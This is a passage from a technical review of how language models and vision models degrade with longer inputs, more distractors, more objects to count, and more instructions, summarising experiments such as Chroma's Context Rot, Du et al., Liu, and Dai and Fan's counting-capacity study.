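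Suppose there are N people, R kinds of relation and k steps in the chain. To answer without mistakes in a single pass, a model needs either a large network to look up the facts or long vectors that store every possible chain for each person in advance. In Ravfogel and colleagues' constructions, the first option needs a network width proportional to N × R, and the second needs a vector length proportional to R^k × log N. They also proved that no single-pass design can do much better on both at once. If the model writes down the answer to each step, vectors of length on the order of R × log N + k are enough. With 10 kinds of relation and 4 steps, this replaces the factor R^k, which is 10,000, with R, which is 10.

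The same study shows how much a bound can depend on the assumed representation. In earlier theory, each person was given a random vector, and the number of attention or network parameters had to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn the vectors, so that each could contain the facts about that person. The number of these parameters then has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of people. The facts still take up space in the vectors, but they are easier to look up there.

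Search can avoid other limits by reducing the number of distractors before the model reads anything. In the earlier example, accuracy was at most 35% with 10,000 distractors. If a search step keeps only 100 of them, the maximum rises to 99%. If the search also misses the evidence in 5% of cases, and the model can't answer without that evidence, the maximum is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%. If it missed the evidence two times out of three, the maximum would be 33%, lower than if the model read everything. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore recommend separately measuring how often search finds the evidence and how often the model then answers correctly.

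Tools remove some limits. A model that can't reliably count repeated items in one pass can write a program to count them, and a recurrent model can reopen a file it has only partly retained. The model still has to call the tool when it's needed, and call it correctly.

Written reasoning takes up space in the same context window, and it doesn't always prevent a decline, as the GraphWalks results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. The model could write down each step of the search, but each step still required finding the right links among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

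## Controlled experiments on input length

Longer inputs usually contain more text that could mislead a model, so scores split by length can't show whether errors come from the number of tokens or their content. In theory, length alone could cause errors, even if the added text were blank, because the model rarely saw such long distances between tokens in training. The added text could also compete with the evidence for the model's attention, depending largely on how closely the two resemble each other. Controlled experiments can help separate these causes by changing only the text around the question and its evidence.

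The answer affects how people should prepare inputs. If length itself causes errors, every unnecessary page reduces accuracy, and users should cut as much as they can. If the errors come from text that resembles or contradicts the evidence, users can leave harmless pages in and should remove old drafts and near-duplicates instead.

### Early experiments on position and padding

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson F. Liu and colleagues, showed that models used facts at the beginning or end of an input better than facts in the middle. Position can therefore change accuracy even when length stays the same. If experimenters add text in a way that also moves the evidence towards the middle, they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of position, so later experiments usually fix the position or vary it separately.

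*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) kept a reasoning task the same and padded the input around it. The models reasoned worse even though the padded inputs were still short by current standards. That made length itself a plausible cause, but padding also adds text that can distract a model.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, extended this kind of test to 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all among the leading models in mid-2025. Chroma develops retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models do better with short, selected inputs, but it has published the code so that others can repeat the tests.

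Most of the experiments were needle tasks at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. The surrounding text came from essays by the investor Paul Graham or from research papers. In one task, the needle was a sentence saying that the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate was to write every week, and the model had to answer what that advice was. Hong and colleagues also wrote four distractors, such as a similar sentence about advice from a college professor.

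Accuracy fell as inputs grew in every experiment. It fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these losses grew with input length. When models failed with four distractors present, GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to say they could find no answer. The needle's position made no notable difference on this task, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*.

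Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to length because they kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the amount of irrelevant text. But they chose needles that fit the topics of the surrounding text. They searched that text to make sure it contained no other answer, though it could still contain passages that resembled the needle. In the Graham essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, but in the research papers the needle's topic made hardly any difference.

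In another experiment, Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which destroyed its line of argument but kept its length and vocabulary the same. Accuracy averaged over the 18 models was higher with the shuffled text, so length can't be the whole explanation. They had expected the opposite, since a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay, and they don't know why shuffling helped.

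A more realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version, even when they reasoned before answering. The Claude models had the largest gap, largely because they declined to answer more often. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history lacked the dates needed to answer, although they were there. The results are good evidence that selecting relevant text helps, but they do not show why, because removing over 99% of the history removes most of the distractors and the need to search, as well as shortening the input.

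Hong and colleagues also asked models to copy lists of 25 to 10,000 words in which one word differed from the rest, such as a single "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". All the models got worse as the lists grew, and some began to write words that were not in the list. But the output had to be as long as the input, and the lists repeated the same word almost throughout, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of input length either.

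### The case for length: losses with the added text hidden

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to eliminate the need to search the input. They put all the evidence at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programming problems (HumanEval) and adding three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate run, they asked each model to copy out the problem word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

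Llama 3.1 8B could still find MMLU problems when filler extended the input to 30,000 tokens. It copied 970 of 1,000 perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. In one example of this kind of failure, a model was given a simple algebra problem followed by 25,000 blank spaces. It wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it could not continue without the value of x2.

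The main test used Graham's essays as filler, which might distract a model even though they are unrelated to the problems. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the test with blank spaces instead. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the two small open models they tested, still lost between 7 and 48 points at 30,000 spaces. When the evidence was moved next to the question, so that only the total length grew, scores still fell by up to 20 points.

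The strictest version of the experiment hid the filler from the attention mechanism. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short input. But the position numbers still counted the hidden tokens, so a question after 30,000 hidden tokens was 30,000 places from the evidence. The table gives the results.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change with 30,000 hidden tokens (points) | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 hidden tokens (points) |
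|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Even the smallest loss, 7.9 points, is almost a quarter of Mistral's score without filler. Only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed. Hidden tokens receive no attention, so neither distraction nor competition for attention can explain the losses. Du and colleagues connect them to the position bias that An and colleagues had traced to how seldom models encounter the largest distances in training.

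The larger commercial models were much less sensitive. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. On the other three tasks, GPT-4o lost 1.0 to 7.0 points, while Gemini lost 1.8 and 3.9 points on two and gained 6.2 on the third. Du and colleagues could not hide tokens inside these models because that requires access to the attention mechanism. The large losses in the table were measured on two small models and may not occur in newer or larger ones.

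Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copied out the relevant text, then received only that text and the question in a new, short request. With about 26,000 tokens of filler essays in the input, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on question-answering tasks from RULER. The remedy works only if the model copies the right text, and it removes the filler's content as well as its length.

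### The case for content: neutral and contradicting text at the same length

Liu, whose attention formula appeared in the previous section, compared different kinds of filler at the same length. Each input contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", always in the same place, and the question asked for that code. The filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (more statements about secret codes, with the object drawn at random from 51 nouns). In another condition, Liu hid neutral filler in the same way as Du and colleagues.

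Besides accuracy, Liu measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer:

loss = ln(p_short ÷ p_filler)

Here p_short is the probability of the right answer without filler, and p_filler is the probability with it. A loss of 0 means the filler had no effect, and a loss of 1.20 means the probability fell to 30% of its original value. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

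| Filler | Accuracy at 32K tokens | Median loss at 32K tokens | Probability of the right answer, relative to no filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 96% to 99% | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Neutral, hidden | 48% to 54% | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing, visible | 11% to 21% (range for 8K to 32K) | 4.76 | 0.9% |

The neutral accuracies cover all three fillers, and the neutral losses are for random numbers. Accuracy with visible neutral filler stayed between 96% and 100% at all lengths up to 32K tokens. Three of the other four models gave similar results up to 4K tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had an accuracy of 91% at only 2,048 tokens.

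Liu's objection to masking, the method of hiding tokens, rests on the first two rows. Both inputs have the same length and the same distance between evidence and question, but hiding the filler lowered the score by about 46 points, while leaving it visible barely changed the score. If length had caused the loss with hidden filler, visible filler should have caused at least as large a loss. Liu's explanation is that masking creates a situation unlike anything in training, in which a model reads a few words and then jumps 30,000 places with nothing in between. The loss would then come from that jump rather than from the length of the text.

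This objection is convincing for finding a single fact, but weaker for the reasoning tasks on which Du and colleagues based their claim. When Liu repeated their masking test on MMLU with two other models, scores also fell, by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens. The comparison with visible filler extends only to 4,096 tokens, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the same text hidden and 36.0% with blank spaces. Blank spaces did far more harm than ordinary text, so they are a poor way to measure the effect of length alone.

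The essays in the main test by Du and colleagues, however, were visible and unrelated to the problems. About 7,000 tokens of them cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding three numbers from 96% to less than half that, while its score for copying out the problem fell by only 8 points. Neither the gap created by masking nor the peculiar effect of blank spaces can explain that result. Unrelated text may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when a model just has to find a fact, but much more when it has to work with several. Liu accepts that length may affect reasoning even though competition dominates retrieval.

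Liu also measured the share of attention that the evidence received in each of 126,473 trials on five models. The logarithm of that share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of input length explained 2% to 8%. Input length ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens in these trials, which limited how much of the variance it could explain. But the pattern was similar from 8K to 32K tokens on two models, where attention explained about a third of the variance and length explained 2% to 3%.

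The correlation does not show that low attention caused the errors, because Liu did not test whether changing the attention improved the answers. The tests also use only one artificial task, and no model in the retrieval tests has more than 3 billion parameters.

Because Liu drew the objects in the competing filler at random, some of the statements gave a different code for the river itself. An input of 32K tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average. As Liu describes the task, nothing in the text indicated which code was right, so a person would also have to guess.

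If an input contains k rival codes and no clue to the right one, a model minimizes its average loss by giving each of the k + 1 candidates the same probability. This unavoidable loss is ln(k + 1). The table compares it with the losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

| Rival codes in the input | Measured loss | Smallest average loss possible without a clue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
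| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

About half of the measured loss was therefore unavoidable, and the rest could come from a model that confidently picked one of the candidates. Accuracy was 97% to 100% on inputs without a rival code, even when they contained many statements about other objects. Liu's experiment shows most clearly that unresolved contradictions are harmful at any length. It is less informative about text that only resembles the evidence, because every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction.

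### Outdated values of the same item

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, avoid this ambiguity by asking the model for the last value of each item. The model reads a stream of updates to 46 items, in mixed order. The input resembles a patient's record in which staff enter a new blood pressure reading several times a day. Psychologists use similar tests on people, and call the effect of old information on the recall of new information proactive interference.

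Wang and Sun raised the number of updates per item from 3 to 400 and tested models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount, whether from 4 to 8 or from 100 to 200. Larger models declined more slowly. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped only a little.

With few updates, most of the wrong answers were values from just before the last one. With more updates, the models returned much older values, and eventually values that had never appeared in the input. These errors suggest interference from earlier values, because a model that merely lost information in a long text would not be especially likely to return an earlier value of the same item. The result also agrees with Liu's in a task that has a definite right answer.

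However, the input grew along with the interference, from 138 updates in total to 18,400. Wang and Sun tried to control for this by keeping the stream of updates the same and varying how many items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two items and below 5% with 46. This shows that accuracy can collapse at a constant input length, but the test varied the number of answers rather than the number of outdated values. A more direct control would replace the outdated values with neutral text of the same length.

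The order of the updates also mattered. When all the updates for one item came before those for the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped to almost zero, whereas in the other arrangement it declined gradually. A test that uses only one arrangement could therefore be misleading about how much warning a user would have before a model fails.

Among 30 open models, model size predicted resistance to interference (p = 0.005), while the length of the context window did not (p = 0.89). Together they explained only 26% of the variation, so other differences between models matter too. A larger window is no evidence that a model will pick out the current value in frequently updated records.

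### Misleading passages in longer inputs

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used real text and longer inputs. They took questions from four public collections and hid the passage containing the answer among other text. Some of this text consisted of hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer. The rest was either random Wikipedia passages or a few simple sentences repeated many times. They tested several input lengths, including 128K tokens, and changed only the share of hard distractors at each length.

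Most of the harm came from the first few hard distractors. For Qwen2.5-7B at 128K tokens, on one collection with repeated sentences filling the rest of the input, raising the share of hard distractors from 0% to 10% caused 58% of the total fall in accuracy. If every distractor had done equal harm, the figure would have been 10%. The pattern appeared in most combinations of model, collection and length, including those with an 80-billion-parameter model.

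Attention may explain this. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in the small set of heads that find relevant passages. On average, a token in a hard distractor had about 340 times the weight of a token in the repeated sentences. When hard distractors made up 10% of the distracting text, they therefore received about 97% of its total weight, and adding more could change little. Removing misleading passages from an input may then help very little until almost all of them are gone.

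These results favour content as the cause, but another experiment by Gao and colleagues favours length. They started with inputs of 131K tokens and removed passages in steps until 27K remained. In one version they removed only hard distractors, and in the other only random passages. As the input shrank to 47K tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both. In the second version, about 26K tokens of hard distractors remained in the input at every step, so the improvement must have come from removing random text.

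Competition for attention does not easily explain this. If random passages had as little weight as the repeated sentences, removing 105K tokens of them would have the same effect as removing about 300 tokens of hard distractors. Random Wikipedia passages may compete more strongly, since some will mention similar names or dates. The other possibility is that length itself matters once inputs are well above 32K tokens, the longest Liu tested.

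The two versions differed only at the shortest lengths, where removing hard distractors left almost none and gave higher accuracy. Gao and colleagues conclude that keeping misleading passages out of the input is better than filtering some out later. They caution that getting the share of such passages close to zero is hard in practice.

Gao and colleagues also intervened on attention, which Liu had not done, by lowering the softmax temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 1 to 0.9. This should have concentrated attention on the passage with the answer, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors, probably because the model was trained at a temperature of 1. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a model trained to focus its attention better would make fewer errors.

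### Texts left at their natural length

Adding filler or cutting text can change more than the length, so Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, compared unaltered texts of different lengths. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 questions about short passages from the SQuAD collection and 500 about whole stories from the NarrativeQA collection. They expressed each text's length as a share of the 128K-token window.

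The F1 score averaged 0.565 for texts that filled no more than 40% of the window. It fell from 0.556 to 0.302 between 40% and 50%, and stayed low up to 95%. Wang and colleagues put the threshold at 43.2% and advise users of this model to stay below 40%, or about 51,000 tokens.

This design keeps the texts intact but does not separate length from difficulty. The short texts came from SQuAD and the long ones from NarrativeQA, and a question about one paragraph is usually easier than a question about a whole plot. The switch between datasets can't directly explain the sharp fall, because all the texts filling 20% to 95% of the window came from NarrativeQA. But the stories and questions differ on either side of the threshold. NarrativeQA also mixes film scripts with books, which are probably longer on average, so the kind of text may change with length too.

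The analysis has more serious problems. Before looking for a threshold, Wang and colleagues discarded every answer that scored exactly 0 or 1. Their scoring rule gives a 1 to any response that contains the full reference answer, so they removed the clearly right answers along with the wrong ones. Suppose the model answered 80% of questions fully at one length and 20% at another, with the same average score on its partly correct answers. The remaining scores would have the same average at both lengths. A fall in those scores may therefore not reflect the fall in accuracy that users would see.

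They also searched for the threshold only between 30% and 60% of the window, and in one method between 35% and 55%, so they could not have reported a threshold at 20% or 70% even if performance fell sharply there. The five methods gave similar estimates, from 41.8% to 45.0%, but four of them use the same procedure to select candidates, so their agreement adds little confidence.

A calculation from the model's position encoding supports the threshold less than it appears to. Wang and colleagues calculate that the encoding repeats after about 62,800 tokens, or 48% of the window, but their own formula puts the threshold at 0.4 to 0.5 times that number, or only 19% to 24% of the window. The calculation also uses a single rotation speed, whereas the encoding combines many, so two positions that look alike in one part of a vector can still differ in the others.

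Results from one model on one type of task can't support a general 40% rule, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Other results contradict such a rule. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same size window as Qwen, lost more than half of its accuracy at adding numbers by the time the input filled about 5% of the window. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on MRCR v2 with inputs that filled more than half of a window eight times as long.

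### Where the results conflict, and an experiment to decide

Every experiment that varied content at a fixed length found an effect on accuracy, whether the experiment varied misleading passages, contradictions or even the order of sentences. Token count alone is therefore a poor predictor of errors, and studies that fill their inputs with competing text will tend to report shorter effective context lengths than studies that use neutral filler.

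Findings differ on how much harmless text reduces accuracy. Liu found almost no reduction when small models had to find one fact in up to 32K tokens. Du and colleagues found large reductions at similar lengths when small models had to calculate or reason, and Gao and colleagues found that removing random passages from much longer inputs improved accuracy. These results are compatible if harmless text affects reasoning more than retrieval, or if it affects retrieval only above 32K tokens. But the studies also used different models, fillers and tasks, any of which could explain the difference.

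Researchers could settle much of this by asking a large current model the same 400 questions at input lengths of 30K, 100K, 300K and 900K tokens, with the evidence at the same relative position each time. Half of the tests would require the model to find one fact, and the other half to combine several facts in a calculation. Each type of task would use three kinds of filler: neutral prose, neutral prose with 20 competing passages, and competing passages that grow in number with the input length. A date on each passage would identify the right answer, so the model would not have to guess when passages contradict each other.

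If length itself causes errors, accuracy should fall even when only neutral prose is added. If only competition matters, accuracy should stay level as neutral prose is added and fall as the number of competing passages grows. The condition with exactly 20 competing passages would show whether the same amount of misleading text does more harm in a longer input. Comparing the two tasks would show whether Liu's result for retrieval extends to reasoning.

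With 400 questions per condition, the margin of error at 90% accuracy is about 3 points, small enough to detect losses like those in the table for Llama and Mistral. The experiment would take about 3.2 billion input tokens, less than 2% of what Roig used to test 35 models on documents. It would use only visible text and need no access to the models' attention, so independent researchers could run it on commercial models as well as open ones.

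## Experiments on the number of objects, items and instructions

A short input can also overload a model if it contains many things to find, count or obey. Researchers often test this with a single picture, a brief list or a page of rules. These inputs leave the context window almost empty, so the errors can't come from the large distances between tokens studied in the previous section.

### An image detector with 100 slots

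Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced DETR, a model that finds the objects in a photograph and draws a box around each one. DETR has 100 slots, each starting as a learned vector. The model turns every slot into either one object, with a label such as "dog" and a box, or the answer "no object". During training, software pairs each real object with a different slot and teaches the unpaired slots to answer "no object". *MDETR* (2021), which builds on this design, calls the number of slots a de facto upper bound on the number of objects the model can detect at once.

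In an appendix, Carion and colleagues tested DETR as the number of objects approached this limit. They repeated one small picture on a 10 × 10 grid and blanked out random cells, which changed the number of objects without changing their size. They ran the test 100 times with different cells blanked out, using pictures of dogs, people and apples. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible, a utilisation of 0.5. Beyond that it missed more and more, and with all 100 visible it found only 30 on average.

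The number of objects DETR found fell from 50 to 30 as more were added, so the extra objects made it miss some that it could otherwise have found. If the slots had simply filled up, the number found would have levelled off. The design limits DETR to 100 objects, but it never reached that limit in the test.

Carion and colleagues think the likely cause is that such images are very different from anything in the training data. DETR was trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to lecture slides from UT Austin (2021), a COCO training image has 7 labelled objects on average and 63 at most, so a typical image used 7% of the slots and none used more than 63%. However, DETR does not always fail when an image contains more objects of one kind than any training image did. It found all 24 giraffes in an image the researchers had assembled, although no training image contained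 more than 13. The researchers acknowledge that the grid test can't separate the effect of an unusual number of objects from that of an unusual-looking picture.

DETR's benchmark average did not reflect this weakness. Its average precision on COCO, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false reports, was 42.0. An improved version of Faster R-CNN, an older detector of about the same size, also scored 42.0. Few COCO images contain close to 50 objects, so failures on crowded images hardly affect the score. Despite the equal averages, DETR scored 6 points lower than Faster R-CNN on small objects and 8 points higher on large ones.

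Later detectors have more slots or fill them differently. *RQFormer* (2023) describes a detector for aerial images, which often contain many tightly packed objects. Increasing its slots from 100 to 500 raised mean average precision from 60.2% to 67.3% and added only about 0.1 million parameters. Slots can also be wasted when several of them describe nearly the same box. On one set of aerial images, *RQFormer* reports 15.2% near-duplicates in an earlier detector and 0.8% in its own. *What Are Expected Queries in End-to-End Object Detection?* (2022) combines DETR's slots with the dense grid of candidate boxes that older detectors use. These changes help on crowded images, but an average gain of 7 points does not show how many objects an image can contain before a detector starts to miss some.

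### Counting objects in photographs

Language models that accept images can also fail when a picture contains only a few objects. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models on pictures of 1 to 20 simple shapes. Accuracy was very high with up to 5 objects and dropped sharply with 6 or more.

Errors depended on how similar the objects were as well as how many there were. Models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. In a second task, they had to say whether a picture contained a particular object. They always found a green circle, even among 50 red ones. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with 5 objects and fell substantially as more were added. As with competing text, objects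 that resembled the target reduced accuracy much more than objects that didn't.

*CountQA* (Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 1,528 questions about 1,001 photographs of everyday scenes, such as fruit in a bowl or cars in a car park. The researchers took the photographs themselves and counted the objects on the spot, where they could look behind anything that blocked the view. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 42.9% of its counts exactly right. Its accuracy fell from 60.3% for 1 to 5 objects to 44.0% for 6 to 10 and 39.3% for 11 to 20. Above 50 objects, the top model got only 13.9% right, and most others were in single digits.

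Half of the true counts in CountQA are 9 or lower, so the average score mostly reflects small counts. A shop that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count stock on full shelves would have got wrong counts far more often than average. Many of the model's wrong answers were close, though. Its score rises to 58.3% if answers within 10% of the true count are also accepted. That whole gain came from counts of ten or more, because with fewer objects even an error of one is more than 10%. A user who needs only an estimate could therefore give the model more objects to count than one who needs the exact number.

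Newer models still have trouble with crowded pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 17 tasks that people solve by looking repeatedly at different parts of an image, such as counting the separate loops in a tangle of rope. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. In one typical failure, a model counted five or six of ten items and stopped. Agents that could write and run their own image-processing code solved 24.7% to 50.6%.

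The gap between models and people is too large for the test's small size to explain. But each task has only five problems, so a score of zero on one task is compatible with a true accuracy of 40%. The main results also aren't split by the number of objects, and many of the tasks involve tracing or comparing shapes as well as counting. The results show that models newer than those in *CountQA* still have the weakness, but not how many objects it takes for the weakness to appear.

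### Counting capacity: how many identical items a model can count

Errors in counting objects in photographs may come from poor vision as well as poor counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, removed vision from the task by giving models a line of text such as "a, a, a, a" and asking how many times the letter occurred. They told the models to reply with a single number and accepted only exact answers. They started with one letter and added one at a time, asking once at each length. The models could not use tools, since a short program could count the letters at any length.

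To find the limit, Dai and Fan used the change-point method described earlier, but required accuracy to be above one half up to the change point and below one half beyond it:

p₁ > ½ > p₂

The counting capacity is the length at this change point, where a model stops being right most of the time. Without the condition, the method might pick a point where accuracy fell only from 100% to 95%. Dai and Fan also accepted a split only if it fitted clearly better than a single accuracy for all lengths. They did not use the first wrong answer as the limit, because in 284 of 296 measurements the model answered correctly at greater lengths.

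The study measured how many items 205 models could count reliably, testing many of them both with and without reasoning. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4. A list of 50 letters separated by commas takes about 100 tokens. The median model stopped counting reliably when the input filled 0.045% of its context window.

A change point suits these results because accuracy fell steeply, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a range equal to a tenth of the capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, was still right at least 80% of the time at 313 items, but no more than 20% of the time at 345. Repeat measurements usually agreed to within a few percent, although a single one could be off by 20% to 30%.

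The wrong answers could look plausible. Many were round numbers, and others were off by a constant amount. In one run, 32 of the 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made beyond its limit were exactly 100 too low, so checking only the last two digits would not have revealed them.

Capacity has grown much more slowly than context windows.

| Release year | Models | Median counting capacity | Median context window (tokens) |
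|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 82 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 77 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

From 2023 to 2026, the median context window grew by a factor of about 80, while the median capacity grew by a factor of 1.6. The 2023 median is uncertain because it comes from only four models, but the contrast is almost as clear from 2024 onwards. Widening the context window evidently does little to help models handle this kind of load.

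### The effects of reasoning and formatting

Dai and Fan tested whether written reasoning, which lets a model keep intermediate results, helps with counting. They compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. Some models changed a lot, with GPT-5.2's capacity rising from 113 to 152 and Claude Sonnet 4's falling from 382 to 290.

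Dai and Fan's explanation is that notes help only when a model can connect them to a place in the input. A model that writes "42 so far" halfway through a row of identical letters has no way to find the 42nd letter again. Their object-tracking test supports this explanation. Models had to follow four objects through a series of swaps. Each swap was distinct, and the positions were easy to write down. Reasoning increased the number of swaps that 12 of the 13 models could follow, with a median increase of 4.6 times.

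The limit on output length may have hidden some of the benefit for counting. Each answer could use at most 8,192 tokens, and 16 of the 77 models reached that limit while still reasoning. With a limit four times as large, the capacity of these 16 models rose by a median of about 12 items, but ten of them still ran out of tokens. The median difference across all 77 pairs rose only from zero to one item, so a larger limit would matter for some models but probably not for most.

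Formatting also changed the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by the section sign (§). The same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's limit from 370 to 42 but hardly affected Gemini 3.7 Flash. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models explained 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and formatting alone explained 6%. The rest came from measurement noise and from formats that affected some models more than others. The ranking of models is therefore fairly stable across formats, but a model's limit in one format predicts its limit in another poorly.

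Counting one kind of item in a mixed list is even harder than counting identical items. When answering immediately, six open-weight models were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts well below their capacity for identical items. Counting the overdue invoices in a list is an example of this harder task.

Dai and Fan also applied a simple calculation to the vectors inside these six models. Beyond the limit, the result in an early layer still rose with the true count, though less steeply than below the limit. In the last layer, the result fell as the count rose. Some information about the count was still in the model but did not reach the answer, so reading the whole input is not enough to produce the right number.

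### What counting capacity may predict

Dai and Fan tested models on counting identical letters, a task few people need done, because each letter changes the total but no letter shows what the total is. They think this resembles long projects where the next step depends on everything done so far. They compared the models' counting capacity with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

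Counting capacity and the time horizon remained correlated, at 0.74, after Dai and Fan controlled for general ability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. This was the highest such correlation among the benchmarks with enough data, and it stayed statistically significant after a correction for screening 66 of them. However, it rests on only 24 models. It is also unclear whether adding counting capacity improves predictions of the time horizon, because the estimated improvement ranges from a clear loss to a clear gain.

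They warn that they have not shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks. Comparing their list of models with the MRCR v2 scores for conversations of 512K to 1M tokens gives further reason for caution.

| Model | Counting capacity, reasoning off | Counting capacity, reasoning on | MRCR v2, 512K to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 | 32.2% |
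| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 | 73.8% |

Both measures fell from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, counting capacity fell by almost half while the MRCR score doubled. Opus 4.8 had a capacity of only 109 to 133, yet it did far better than Opus 4.6 on the long BFS problems in GraphWalks. The sample is small, but it shows that a buyer can't infer a model's skill with long inputs from its counting capacity, or the reverse. The counting test is cheap enough to run separately, since Dai and Fan spent about $200 in total on all the proprietary models.

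### Following many instructions at once

Companies often give a model a long list of rules about content, tone and format, and expect it to follow all of them in every answer. IFScale, a benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), tests this by having models write a business report under 10 to 500 simple rules, each requiring the model to use a given word. With 500 rules, the best of 20 models followed only 68%, so its report lacked 160 of the required words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews these results together with those of many similar studies.

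Performance declined in three ways. Some models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly perfect up to a certain number of rules and then got worse quickly, so testing them with only a few rules would have given little warning of the later fall. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy at a steady rate. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the largest losses early on. At around 150 to 200 rules, models also broke rules near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the start. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 68% figure is not an estimate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

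These scores count each rule separately, whereas a stricter score counts only answers that follow every rule. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), by Eliav, tested five models with 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, practically every answer broke at least one, regardless of the list's format or position in the prompt. As with the 20-fact answers described earlier, the stricter score can fall close to zero while a model still follows most of the rules.

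Instructions also differ in difficulty, so their number alone does not determine how hard they are to follow together. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), by Harada and colleagues, tested GPT-4o on one instruction at a time. The model always followed a ban on commas but met a requirement for a specific character count only 62% of the time. Scores also depend on how answers are checked. With ten instructions at once, a program counted 21% of answers as following all of them, while an AI judge counted 66%.

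Realistic prompts combine several kinds of load. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real agent applications and found that performance generally fell as the instructions became longer or contained more constraints. Even the best model followed all the constraints in fewer than 30% of cases. Longer instructions usually contain more constraints, so this result doesn't show how much of the decline comes from length and how much from the number of constraints. *AGENTIF* suggests splitting such work into smaller tasks with shorter instructions.

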